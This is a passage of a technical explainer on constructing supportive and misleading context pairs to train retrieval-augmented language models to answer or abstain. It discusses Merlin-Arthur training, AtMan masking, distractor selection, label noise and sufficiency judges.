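The definition doesn't decide the answer, because the question already counts the delay in working days. Merlin keeps it only because he has room for two sentences and it has the second-lowest score. So the fact that he kept a sentence doesn't prove that it matters. The gap between 0.15 and 0.74 is better evidence that the deadline decides the answer and the definition doesn't.

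### One ranking or two

Parcalabescu's post describes a simpler rule, in which Merlin and Morgana use a single ranking by importance and hide sentences from opposite ends. This gives the same two selections in the contract file, but the results differ once the model has learned to abstain.

Suppose that after some training, hiding the deadline gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 and abstention 0.90, which leaves only 0.05 for a wrong answer. If the other scores stay the same, the deadline now has the lowest Morgana score in the file, so Morgana keeps it and hides the definition, the parties and the governing law. Under the single ranking, Morgana would still hide the deadline, because the correct answer is least likely without it.

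The two-score rule works as its formula specifies. Morgana looks for wrong answers, and hiding the deadline no longer produces one. But her file now contains enough information to answer the question, so it is not a misleading context, and training the model to abstain on it would be a mistake.

Something like this may have happened in the experiments. Parcalabescu and her co-authors measured how often Morgana's contexts still contained the evidence. Before training, she reliably removed it. After training, that frequency stayed roughly constant as she hid more of the text, and it could even rise when the units were single tokens. They explain that the trained model had become hard to mislead, so her choices could turn into "uninformed guesses". Another possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that her score stops favouring the deciding sentence as soon as the model abstains without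 it.

### Evidence stated twice

Hiding one sentence at a time fails when the context repeats its evidence, because each copy looks unimportant. Suppose we replace the governing-law sentence with an annex that restates the ten-day deadline. If we hide either copy of the deadline, the model can still read the other, so the probability of the correct answer might stay at 0.85 and the probability of abstention at 0.08.

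With the other three rows unchanged, Merlin's highest scores are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, so he hides both copies of the deadline and also the written-form clause. Morgana's scores for the two copies are 0.07 each, the lowest in the file, so she keeps both. The contexts have swapped roles, so training would teach the model to answer when the file has no deadline and to abstain when the deadline appears twice.

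Deiseroth and colleagues recognised this problem in the AtMan paper, mainly because of images. A model processes an image as a grid of patches, and an object such as a panda usually covers several of them, so hiding one patch leaves most of the panda visible. When AtMan suppresses a token, it therefore also suppresses the tokens most similar to it. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them.

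The selection algorithm in the Merlin-Arthur paper has no such step and hides each unit separately. A developer could add one by grouping sentences that are close in meaning. That would catch the annex, but too loose a similarity threshold would also group the deadline with the written-form clause, since both concern reports of defects. Hiding the two together would remove the distractor that makes Morgana's file misleading.

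Another option is to recompute the scores after hiding each sentence. Once Merlin has hidden one copy of the deadline, hiding the other would sharply lower the probability of the correct answer, so he would keep it. This takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 passes to hide three of five sentences, and 684 passes to hide 24 of forty. Recomputing doesn't solve the problem for Morgana, because neither copy looks worth hiding while the other is visible. She may use up her three choices without hiding either.

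### Evidence that works only jointly

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on more than one sentence. Suppose one sentence in the contract allows ten working days to report a defect in standard parts and thirty for custom parts, and another classes the delivered valves as standard parts. Both are deciding evidence, because the first gives the deadlines and the second determines which one applies to the valves.

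If the model uses both sentences, hiding either one lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the ranking finds both. But with the classification hidden, the model might assume that the parts are standard, and the probability of the correct answer would hardly change. Merlin may then hide the classification, and the model would be rewarded for a lucky guess on a context that does not determine the answer.

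Parcalabescu and her co-authors show how this can depend on training, using one HotpotQA question and their smallest model. AtMan picked out neither of the two relevant sentences as helpful before training, one after ordinary fine-tuning, and both after Merlin-Arthur training. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, but it suggests that the ranking is least reliable for multi-hop evidence at the start of training, when the first context pairs are built.

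Even when the ranking is correct and puts both deciding sentences at the top, Morgana hides both, although hiding one would be enough to leave the question open. The model then gets no practice with contexts that contain only half of the evidence. The model trained with Regime Boundary Alignment usually missed this kind of gap. To cover it, a developer would have to make some contexts in which only one of the high-ranking sentences is missing.

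### Answers that do not come from the context

A model that remembers the answer can reproduce it whichever sentence is hidden. The sentences then get nearly equal scores, and small, meaningless differences determine their ranking. The untrained models in the Merlin-Arthur experiments had this problem. As Morgana hid more of the context, the probability of the correct answer fell, but when she hid everything it rose again. Parcalabescu and her co-authors attribute the rise to the models relying on what they had memorised.

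Incidental cues also distort the ranking. If a model relies on a company name that happens to appear next to the answer, hiding the name lowers the probability of the correct answer, so Merlin keeps the name as if it were evidence. In the examples Parcalabescu and her co-authors examined, Merlin's selections before training and after ordinary fine-tuning were noisier than after Merlin-Arthur training, and they often hid the decisive evidence.

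This drawback comes from working without annotation. The advantage is that Morgana removes whatever text the model currently relies on, even if no annotator would have marked it. When that text is only a cue, the model loses a shortcut, but the evidence that decides the answer may still be in the context. Knowing what the model relies on therefore isn't enough to tell whether it should answer or abstain.

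### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who study explanations have long used two tests that are close to what Merlin and Morgana do. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) formalised them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each label. They call such text a rationale, and they test a proposed rationale by removing it and by removing everything else:

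sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(everything but the rationale)

Here p is the probability of the model's original prediction. A good rationale has a sufficiency close to 0, because p is about the same with the rationale alone as with the whole text. It also has a high comprehensiveness, because p falls sharply when the rationale is removed. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.82 on the whole contract file and 0.15 without the deadline sentence, that sentence has a comprehensiveness of 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67.

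AtMan's procedure therefore in effect tests each sentence separately for comprehensiveness. Adding the sufficiency test, in which the model sees only one sentence, distinguishes cases that look the same when sentences are only hidden. The table assumes the model neither remembers the answer nor guesses.

| Type of sentence | Probability of the correct answer when it is the only sentence visible | Probability when it is the only sentence hidden |
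|---|---|---|
| The only deciding sentence | High | Low |
| One of two copies of the deciding sentence | High | High |
| One of two sentences that decide the answer jointly | Low | Low |
| Distractor | Low | High |

Hiding one sentence at a time doesn't distinguish a copy of the evidence from a distractor, because the probability stays high in both cases. Showing one sentence at a time separates those two, but it doesn't distinguish half of the evidence from a distractor. Using both tests identifies all four types but requires a second pass per sentence.

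The same tests can also check a finished pair. In the file with the annex, Merlin's selection contains no deadline, so the probability of the correct answer should fall well below its value on the whole file. But both tests depend on the model's own probabilities. If the model correctly guesses that the valves are standard parts, the period alone will pass as sufficient. A person or a judging model has to read the text to find that error.

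### Sentences or single tokens

AtMan can hide units of any size, from a single token to a whole paragraph. Smaller units locate the evidence more precisely. In the deadline sentence, a token-level search could find that the answer depends on "ten" and hide only that word. But the remaining text would still mention a limit in working days, so a model might guess that 15 days exceeds it.

Smaller units also need more passes. If a context has 40 sentences of 25 tokens each, a sentence-level ranking takes 40 passes and a token-level ranking takes 1,000. Redundancy also gets worse, because the information in one sentence may be spread over several tokens, and each token looks dispensable while the others are visible.

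The AtMan paper includes an example with three questions about the same SQuAD passage. AtMan highlighted all of the marked answer for one question and part of it for another. For the third, it missed the marked answer but highlighted text that seemed related.

Parcalabescu and her co-authors compared sentences and tokens as units in Merlin-Arthur training on SQuAD. The two gave similar accuracy on the full context and similar results on Merlin's and Morgana's contexts, but the contexts built from whole sentences were better grounded. The researchers suggest that with fewer possible selections, the search is more likely to find the sentences that contain the evidence. Sentences therefore seem the better default for context pairs, and they also leave text that a person can read and check.

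### The comparison with an exhaustive search

Ranking sentences individually only approximates the best selection, because it never tests how sentences work in combination. Parcalabescu reports that her group checked AtMan's choices against a search over every possible selection and that "the two agree closely". Her post gives no figures and refers readers to the paper, which calls AtMan a valid approximation to the exhaustive search but also gives no measure of agreement. It is unclear how long the test documents were, or whether they included repeated or multi-hop evidence.

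Developers could run this check on short contexts. There are only ten ways to hide three sentences in the five-sentence file, so ten passes would find the best selection for Merlin and the most damaging one for Morgana. Longer files with known duplicates would be a harder test.

Parcalabescu also argues that an imperfect search can only make the method's guarantee, a lower bound on how much the answers depend on the context, more cautious. This is true of Merlin's search but not of Morgana's. If Merlin misses the most helpful selection, the model answers fewer questions correctly than it could, and the bound comes out too low. If Morgana misses the most damaging selection, the model makes fewer errors than it would against a stronger adversary, and the bound comes out too high. The paper's appendix therefore assumes that Morgana is at least as good as Merlin at finding text that convinces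 the model.

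## Building the supportive and the misleading context

After finding the deciding evidence, a developer has to choose the other text for each context. Those choices determine whether the model can tell the two contexts apart without reading the evidence.

### What to leave around the evidence

A supportive context can contain little besides the deciding evidence, or it can surround that evidence with distractors. Merlin produces the first kind, which is easier to answer from. When Parcalabescu and her co-authors used Merlin to hide a moderate share of the text, untrained models gave the correct answer a higher probability than they did with the full context.

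However, the supportive context should not always be the cleaner of the two. If it were, the model could get every training pair right without reading the evidence, by answering whenever a context was short and tidy and abstaining whenever it was cluttered. In use, a retriever usually returns some distractors along with the evidence, so the model would refuse questions that it could answer. The mixed variant in Regime Boundary Alignment guards against this.

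Models already tend to abstain more when distractors surround the evidence. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using 100 expert-written questions about a reference book on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four open models of 14 to 744 billion parameters had to answer from the supplied text alone. When they saw only the supporting passage, they attempted an answer 81.2 percent of the time, and 67.2 percent of all responses were correct, complete and fully supported. When the passage was surrounded by nine distractors, chosen by comparing GloVe word vectors, these figures fell to 70.2 and 54.5 percent.

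Most of this decline seems to come from the models attempting fewer answers, although Franzone and colleagues attribute most of it to worse answers. In their results, attempts fell by 11.0 points and fully satisfactory responses by 12.7. Training on cluttered supportive contexts would give a model practice at answering in these cases.

It is less certain that distractors on the question's subject do more harm than other text of the same length. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) placed the document that answers each of 270 questions among two or four others. Some of these were on the same subject but lacked the answer. The rest were unrelated documents collected as distractors for other questions, so they came from the same kinds of source and had similar lengths. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3 percent of the questions correctly when given only the document with the answer, 74.8 percent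 with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7 percent with four on the same subject added. But Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four documents on the same subject (72.6 percent) than with four unrelated ones (71.1 percent).

A training set should therefore include both clean and cluttered supportive contexts. When the supportive context is cluttered, the misleading one should contain the same distractors, with one more replacing the deciding passage so that both have the same number of passages. The deciding passage's position should also vary across pairs, or the model could learn to check only one position. Some datasets already include suitable distractors. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question in MuSiQue comes with 20 paragraphs, including one supporting paragraph per reasoning step and hard distractors.

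Deleting filler is also risky, because a sentence that looks like filler may connect the evidence to the question. If an archive holds contracts with several suppliers, the sentence naming the parties shows which contract the deadline comes from. Without it, a reader could not be sure that the ten-day limit applied to this delivery, so the context meant to be supportive would no longer answer the question.

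### What makes a misleading context plausible

A model learns little from a misleading context that obviously has nothing to do with the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) sets two requirements for the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The question should be relevant to the text, since a model could otherwise identify it as unanswerable by counting shared words. The text should also contain a plausible answer, meaning a phrase of the right type, so that the model can't abstain simply because nothing in the text could be an answer. For example, if the question is which company someone founded in 1992, the text should mention a company.

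Suppose the question in the supplier case were how many days the buyer had to report the defect. The written-form clause would be relevant but contains no length of time. A clause granting a 24-month warranty against defects would meet both requirements.

The plausible answers in SQuAD 2.0 misled both models and people. When either answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were the plausible answer that the question's author had marked.

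Developers can build misleading contexts in four main ways. The examples in the table use the original question of whether a notice sent after 15 working days was in time.

| Construction | Example | Too easy when |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the deciding sentence | The contract without its ten-day clause | Nothing left resembles an answer, or the deletion leaves a visible gap |
| Replace the deciding passage with retrieved distractors | Clauses on warranties and on returning defective goods | The distractors are on another subject |
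| Select or generate the most distracting passages | A trade guide noting that buyers often have 20 days, depending on the contract | The passage covers the subject but suggests no answer |
| Edit the question | The whole contract, with a question about notice of a late delivery | Every edit follows the same simple rule |

### Deleting the deciding sentence

Deletion changes the context least. The remaining text comes from the document that contained the answer, so its vocabulary and style still fit the question. Deletion also reproduces the retriever's original error in the supplier case.

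A developer can also delete only part of a sentence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* introduced a way to omit information while keeping the text fluent. In the contract, such a method could cut "within ten working days of finding it" and leave "The buyer must report a defect." The shortened sentence is still grammatical and describes the right duty, but it sets no deadline. Training on such omissions made the models better at detecting insufficient evidence and at judging whether a claim was true.

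If an answer depends on several passages, removing one may be enough to leave it unsupported. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi et al., 2021) composes multi-hop questions from simpler ones, so the intermediate answers, or bridge entities, are known. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three steps. He died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

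MuSiQue makes a question unanswerable by removing the paragraphs that contain a bridge entity. This is safer than removing only the marked evidence, because annotators may have overlooked another paragraph with the same fact. In the example, removing every paragraph that mentions Belfast would break the chain but could leave the paragraph on Northern Ireland's currency, so the context would contain part of the evidence and a tempting answer. Training with Regime Boundary Alignment did not include such cases. The full MuSiQue dataset has about 50,000 questions, in pairs of answerable and unanswerable versions.

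This kind of deletion works only if the later steps depend on the missing one. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Its context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model could easily guess the correct answer even if the paragraph about *Armageddon in Retrospect* were deleted.

Such guessing can be more accurate than careful reading. Suppose a model performs each of k steps correctly with probability p, independently of the others, so it gets them all right with probability pᵏ. If it can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, guessing is more accurate whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and three steps, pᵏ is about 0.73, so a guess that succeeds 80 percent of the time would do better.

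Trivedi and colleagues filter out such questions by running two tests on a trained question-answering model and keeping only the questions where it fails both. In the first test, the model receives the context and one step of the question, with the answer to an earlier step blanked out. If it still answers correctly, the step doesn't depend on the earlier one. In the second test, the model receives a step without any context, and a correct answer means that it doesn't need the context. Developers could apply both tests before building context pairs from multi-hop questions.

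Deleting text can leave a visible gap, which AtMan's masking avoids. Parcalabescu and her co-authors also tried replacing the hidden text with "..." and found similar results during training. This may be because Merlin's and Morgana's contexts contained the same placeholder, so the model could not use it to tell when to abstain.

To train a retriever, the same researchers altered documents by removing the sentence with the answer, scrambling its letters, or replacing it with a sentence from an unrelated text. Replacement would keep a misleading context at roughly its original length, but the new sentence might look out of place. Scrambled letters would make the alteration even more obvious.

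### How much to hide

Merlin and Morgana each hide 60 percent of the text, far more than the single sentence that determines the answer in the supplier case. Parcalabescu and her co-authors chose this share by plotting the probability of the correct answer against the share of text hidden, with one curve for Merlin and one for Morgana.

The two curves start at the same point, because both contexts are the full text when nothing is hidden. They also end at the same point, because the model sees only the question when everything is hidden. For untrained models, Merlin's curve first rose as Merlin removed distracting text, then fell as the filler ran out. Morgana's curve fell as Morgana removed evidence, then rose near the end as the models relied more on memory. With 60 percent hidden, the correct answer reliably had a high probability with Merlin's contexts and a low one with Morgana's on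 all three datasets.

After training, both curves were flatter, and Morgana's no longer rose at the end. The models had apparently learned to abstain instead of recalling an answer when no evidence was left. These curves show where the two contexts differ most in their effect on a model, but they do not establish that training with 60 percent works better than with some other share.

A fixed share also affects short and long texts differently. The algorithm rounds the number of hidden sentences down. In the five-sentence file, it hides three and keeps two. If an answer depended on three of the five sentences, Merlin could not keep them all. In a forty-sentence contract, each context keeps 16 sentences, which gives Merlin plenty of room for the evidence but also leaves more room in Morgana's context for a second copy of the deadline.

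Hiding so much can leave the two contexts with nothing in common. In the five-sentence file, Merlin keeps the deadline and the definition, while Morgana keeps the written-form and governing-law clauses. A model trained only on these two contexts could learn to abstain whenever it saw the written-form clause. Merlin-Arthur training counters this by also training the model to answer from the original context, which contains both the deadline and the written-form clause. The mixed variant in Regime Boundary Alignment serves the same purpose.

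But the original context may add a new cue. Every original context in HotpotQA answers its question, so a model trained on that dataset could learn to answer whenever no text is masked. Contexts in ordinary use are not masked, so the model could then answer even when the evidence is missing. To remove the cue, a developer could add unmasked contexts that lack the evidence, such as the retrieved ones described below.

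Varying the share of the context that is hidden would also help. To train the retriever, Parcalabescu and her co-authors used contexts in which Merlin had hidden 30 or 60 percent and Morgana 60 or 80 percent. For a generator, some pairs could differ by only one or two sentences, which would give the model practice with small differences.

### Replacing the deciding passage with retrieved ones

Replacing the entire deciding passage imitates a search that returns the wrong documents on the right subject. The context keeps its usual number of passages and has no gaps. How likely it is to mislead the model depends mainly on how the developer searches for the replacements.

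Franzone and colleagues compared five ways of choosing distractors. They removed the supporting passage and everything else in the same section of the law book, then filled the context with ten other passages, so the correct response was always to refuse. The table also gives results for contexts containing the supporting passage and nine distractors, where the correct response was to answer. Each percentage covers 400 responses, one from each of the four models to each of the 100 questions.

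| Choice of distractors | Refused, without the supporting passage | Correct, complete and supported, with the supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GloVe (word vectors) | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Contriever (neural search by meaning) | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 74.0% | 61.8% |
| Nomic (neural search by meaning) | 73.8% | 57.5% |

The models refused 95.0 percent of the time on random passages but only about three-quarters of the time on passages from BM25, Contriever or Nomic. With only 100 questions, the results for those three methods are too close to rank. The models were prompted to do the task without extra training, so their refusal rates show how often the passages led them to answer, but not how well a model would learn from those passages.

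Still, the rates may explain why random text makes weak training material. If a model abstains on a random context with probability 0.95, its loss there is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. At 0.738, the rate for Nomic, the loss is about 0.44 bits, roughly six times as large, so training has more to correct.

GloVe's passages were easy to reject on their own, but they harmed performance at least as much as any others when the supporting passage was present. Developers should therefore test distractors both with and without the supporting passage.

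Even a search for similar text can return passages that are too easy if it has few documents to choose from. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested this by matching SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article, chosen by word overlap. They scored three models by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference. The best model scored 83.0 when trained and tested with these paragraphs, but only 67.6 with questions that crowd workers had written to be unanswerable. The models date from 2018, so the gap may be a different size for current ones.

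Franzone and colleagues removed the entire section, which prevents a neighbouring passage from reintroducing the evidence but may also remove the most realistic distractors. A contract probably puts the written-form clause in the same section as the deadline, so removing the section would delete both. If a developer can check each neighbouring passage for the evidence, it is better to keep the ones that lack it.

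### Scoring passages by how distracting they are

Developers can also score individual passages instead of relying on a search method. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, define the distracting effect of a passage d on a question q as

DE(q, d) = 1 − p(abstention | q, d).

They show a model the question with one passage that lacks the answer and instruct it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The score is 1 minus the probability of the first token of that reply, so computing it takes one pass through the model and doesn't require generating text.

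This is the probability of an unsupported answer when the passage lacks the evidence. Unlike Morgana's score, it also counts correct answers that the model recalls from memory.

In one study, a passage counted as hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if below 0.2. On Natural Questions, adding one hard passage alongside the passage with the answer lowered the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 points. Even Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent. Weak passages lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

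The score is most useful for ranking passages for the same question. Its absolute value can be misleading, because a model that ignores the instruction to abstain, as Falcon-3-3B often did, will give every passage a high score. But the models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting, so a developer could probably choose passages with one model and use them to train another.

#### Finding and writing candidates

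Amiraz and colleagues took candidate passages from three sources. For one, they searched by meaning and kept the highest-ranked passage that didn't contain the answer. Passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, made the top passages even more distracting. With better retrieval, the wrong passages that remain may therefore be more likely to mislead the generator.

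The second source was an answer-skewed search. A search by meaning represents the question and each document as vectors and looks for documents close to the question. The skewed version subtracts the vector of the answer first:

E(q) − λE(a).

This steers the search towards text related to the question but not to its answer. The setting λ = 1 worked best. At 0.5 the search returned almost the same documents as before, and at 2 it drifted from the subject. The method suits answers such as names and dates. It would probably do little in the supplier case, where the answer to subtract is just "no".

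The third source was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote four types of passage:

- **Related topic:** For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, the passage gives his son's.
- **Hypothetical:** For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth wedding anniversary, the passage describes an imagined custom in ancient Rome.
- **Negation:** The passage mentions a wrong answer but denies it, for instance by calling it a common misconception.
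- **Modal statement:** The passage offers a wrong answer as a mere possibility, for instance that builders "may have" used a certain method for the pyramids.

Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method. But other methods produced it for about 48 percent of questions, so combining all the methods gave the hardest set. Among the generated passages, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least.

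One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". A related-topic passage names films that used other Willie Nelson songs, and it scored 0.03 or less on six of the seven models. A modal passage reports a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored at least 0.97 on the three smallest models but only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. The more distracting passage connected a film to the song in the question, while mentioning something of the right type, as Rajpurkar and colleagues required, was not enough to distract most of these models.

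Retrieved passages can be more misleading than generated ones. For example, the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network in April 2005. For a question about that date, the search found a passage about episodes that were dubbed by another company and began airing there in 2007. The passage does not describe these as the first episodes on the channel, but it scored 1.0 on all seven models.

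Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that included the reference answer or that a separate inference model judged to imply it. This filter does not catch passages that state a wrong answer. For example, one generated passage about the rhyme "Roses are red" traces the earliest verses of its kind to the French poet Pierre de Ronsard, while the reference answer is Edmund Spenser. Such a passage is close to a contradicting context, for which abstention is no longer clearly the right target. Developers building context pairs would need a second filter for wrong answers.

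### Training on the most distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also used these passages for training. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each one five passages. They built the contexts in three ways:

- **Retrieve:** the top five search results.
- **Rerank:** the top five results after reranking.
- **Hard:** for half of the questions, one passage with the answer and the four most distracting passages; for the other half, the five most distracting passages and none with the answer.

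They then trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each set. The Hard set resembles a collection of supportive and misleading contexts, but its two halves contain different questions. More importantly, the target was always the reference answer, even in the half where none of the five passages contained it. There, the model had to ignore the passages and answer from memory, which training on context pairs is meant to discourage.

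The table shows accuracy after training on the Retrieve set, followed by accuracy after training on the Hard set.

| Test questions | 3B model, no passage with the answer | 3B model, passage with the answer | 8B model, no passage with the answer | 8B model, passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.3 → 21.4% | 57.1 → 55.6% | 21.0 → 32.0% | 62.4 → 59.8% |
| PopQA | 8.8 → 14.9% | 62.6 → 63.6% | 16.6 → 21.6% | 73.2 → 71.2% |
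| TriviaQA | 36.9 → 54.1% | 79.4 → 82.3% | 56.8 → 68.9% | 87.1 → 87.0% |
| WebQA | 20.7 → 35.0% | 55.1 → 58.7% | 28.4 → 36.8% | 59.9 → 59.7% |

Training on the Hard set helped most when no passage contained the answer. It then beat the best alternative, including no training, by 5.3 to 16.1 points for the smaller model and 3.6 to 11.0 points for the larger one. When a passage contained the answer, the smaller model improved on three datasets, while the larger one did slightly worse on all four. Overall accuracy was highest with the Hard set in every case except the larger model on PopQA.

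These averages make the Hard set look somewhat better than it is, because a third of the test contexts were built the same way. On contexts made of ordinary top-five search results, the larger model did worse on all four datasets after training on the Hard set than after training on the Retrieve set. On Natural Questions, for instance, it scored 51.8 instead of 54.9 percent. The smaller model also did worse on Natural Questions and PopQA, but better on TriviaQA and WebQA.

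The study gives stronger support for this way of finding difficult passages than for training only on them. It doesn't show whether the same passages would help a model learn to abstain, because none of the training examples required abstaining. Performance fell on ordinary search results, which is a reason to mix in contexts like those the retriever normally returns.

### Editing the question

A developer can also keep the context unchanged and edit the question so that the context no longer answers it. This produces two questions with one context rather than a pair of contexts, but the model still has to answer one question and abstain on the other.

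SQuAD 2.0 is the best-known example. Crowd workers saw a paragraph along with questions it could answer, and wrote 53,775 new questions that it could not. One paragraph describes wildlife laws that met with little opposition, and a new question asks which laws faced significant opposition. Another question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible but wrong answer.

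Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions. The writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21 percent of them and replaced a word with its opposite in 20 percent. Fifteen percent asked about something incompatible with what the text described, 9 percent added or removed a negation, and 4 percent set a condition that nothing in the paragraph met. Another 24 percent asked for information that the paragraph did not provide. The remaining 7 percent were actually answerable.

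Because the context stays the same, its length, style and clutter can't help the model decide whether to abstain, but the edited question might. If negations appear mostly in unanswerable questions, for instance, the model can use them as a cue. Simple automatic edits are especially easy to detect. When a program replaced names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, the best model from 2018 reached an F1 score of 89.6, compared with 67.6 on the questions that people wrote.

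Question edits are more useful for teaching the model to match the evidence to the question than for imitating a failed search, because the retriever changes the context and not the question. In the example about late delivery, the contract still contains a ten-day deadline, but only for reporting defects. A model that had only learned to look for a deadline would answer, instead of checking what the deadline applied to and abstaining. Edited questions could also cover cases such as negation, where the model trained with Regime Boundary Alignment often failed to abstain.

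## Checking the pairs for wrong labels and giveaway cues

A context pair may have a wrong label because the misleading context still establishes the correct answer or the supportive one doesn't. Even if both labels are right, the pair can fail if a model can use a giveaway cue, such as length, to tell the contexts apart without reading the evidence.

Wrong labels are easy to produce. In the supplier case, a developer might delete the ten-day clause but overlook an annex that repeats it. The remaining text still shows that the notice was late, but the example is labeled for abstention. The opposite error can occur in the valve example if the supportive context keeps the two deadlines but loses the sentence that classes the valves as standard parts. Human writers make such errors too. In SQuAD 2.0, 7 percent of the supposedly unanswerable questions had an answer.

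### What 10 percent wrong labels do to training

Suppose a developer builds 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them the misleading context still contains the evidence, and in another 100 the supportive context lacks part of it. Then 100 of the 1,000 contexts with enough evidence to answer their question are wrongly labeled "abstain", and 100 of the 1,000 without enough evidence are wrongly labeled "answer".

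A model that reads every context perfectly still cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it does best by answering with probability 0.9 when the evidence is present and 0.1 when it is missing. Its loss is then 0.47 bits, the same as that of the model in the earlier example that looked only at word overlap. With correct labels, its loss would be 0.

Suppose that every context labelled "abstain" has a placeholder where the developer cut some text. The placeholder matches the label even when the label is wrong, so a model that relies only on placeholders reaches a loss of 0. If all the labels were correct, careful reading would also reach a loss of 0. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, any cue that predicts the label more than 90 percent of the time gives a lower loss than careful reading.

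The same errors distort a test set. A perfect reader would score 90 percent on these pairs, so a model that scored 100 percent would have learned to rely on something other than what the passages say.

Labeling errors tend to cluster, which can make them more harmful than random errors. Random errors might not change many replies, since a model that answers with probability 0.9 still prefers to answer. But suppose the annotators marked only the clause in the main text, so all 100 surviving copies of the evidence are in annexes. If no other training context gives its deadline only in an annex, all the contexts that do are labeled "abstain". The model can then learn to abstain on any contract that puts its deadline in an annex.

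### Judging whether a context suffices

To find wrong labels, a developer can have a second language model judge whether each context settles its question. Joren and colleagues instruct the judge that a context is sufficient if, given the information in it, the question has a plausible answer. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The judge does not need the reference answer.

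Their examples show how strict the definition is. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille is enough. Similarly, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. It would be enough for the context to say that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

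A context counts as sufficient even if the answer it states is false. This suits the check on misleading contexts, because a context that states a wrong answer doesn't belong among them either. For supportive contexts, the developer also has to check that the stated answer matches the reference answer.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult combinations of question and context by hand, then compared how well five methods reproduced those labels. The counts below follow from their reported precision, recall and accuracy.

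| Method | Sufficient contexts missed, of 62 | Insufficient contexts accepted, of 53 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 4 | 4 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 8 | 7 | 87.0% |
| FLAMe, a smaller judging model | 4 | 10 | 87.8% |
| TRUE-NLI, which tests whether the context implies the reference answer | 17 | 3 | 82.6% |
| Search for the reference answer as a string | 15 | 7 | 80.9% |

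String search is fairly accurate overall, but it misses about a quarter of the sufficient contexts, which is the more serious error when the aim is to confirm that the evidence is gone. If 100 of 1,000 misleading contexts still contained the evidence, then at these error rates string search would leave about 24 of them in the training set, and the best judge about 6. After the developer discards everything flagged as sufficient, roughly 3 percent of the remaining labels would be wrong with string search and under 1 percent with the judge. String search would also discard about 119 correctly labeled contexts, and the judge about 68. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 115 examples.

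A judge may do better on short texts. In *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026), GPT-4o was almost always right when it compared one added passage with the passage that held the answer, but it was considerably less accurate when it classified a full set of five. A developer can therefore check each replacement passage separately before checking the whole context. The whole context still needs to be checked because two passages together may settle a question that neither settles alone.

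#### Auditing a sample by hand

The judge can share the weaknesses of the model in training, so people should also check a sample of the pairs. An auditor should see a question and one context without its label, then either write down the answer or note that the context doesn't settle it. If an audit of 100 randomly chosen misleading contexts finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it finds 7, the rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent.

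A second sample can cover the contexts where the judge disagrees with the label. Errors are more common there, so the developer should count this sample separately.

The disagreement can be large. Joren and colleagues drew 500 questions from the subset of MuSiQue labeled answerable, and their judge classed 55.4 percent of the contexts as insufficient. Either many contexts lack a fact needed for the answer, or the judge is too strict about questions that combine up to four facts. We can't tell which from the 115 test cases, because none of them came from MuSiQue.

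### Questions the model can answer from memory

If a model answers correctly from a misleading context, that doesn't prove some evidence for the answer survived in the context. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly on 35 to 62 percent of insufficient contexts. Testing the model closed-book, with no context at all, identifies many of the questions where memory could explain a correct answer.

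When the model can answer a question correctly from memory, hiding sentences in the context has little effect on its answer, so the developer should use annotation or a judge to find the evidence. These questions can stay in the training set because they give the model practice at abstaining when it remembers an answer that the context doesn't support. Counting them separately shows how much of the training set they make up.

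In a closed-book run, a correct guess can also look like a memorised answer. The model can't have memorised the contract in the supplier case, but it has an even chance of guessing "no". The developer can ask again about a notice sent after 5 working days, for which the correct answer is "yes". A model that replies "no" both times is guessing.

The closed-book run also doesn't catch every answer that depends on memory. Joren and colleagues removed the questions that the model could answer closed-book and still found correct answers on insufficient contexts. An incomplete context may supply one fact and leave the model to remember or guess another.

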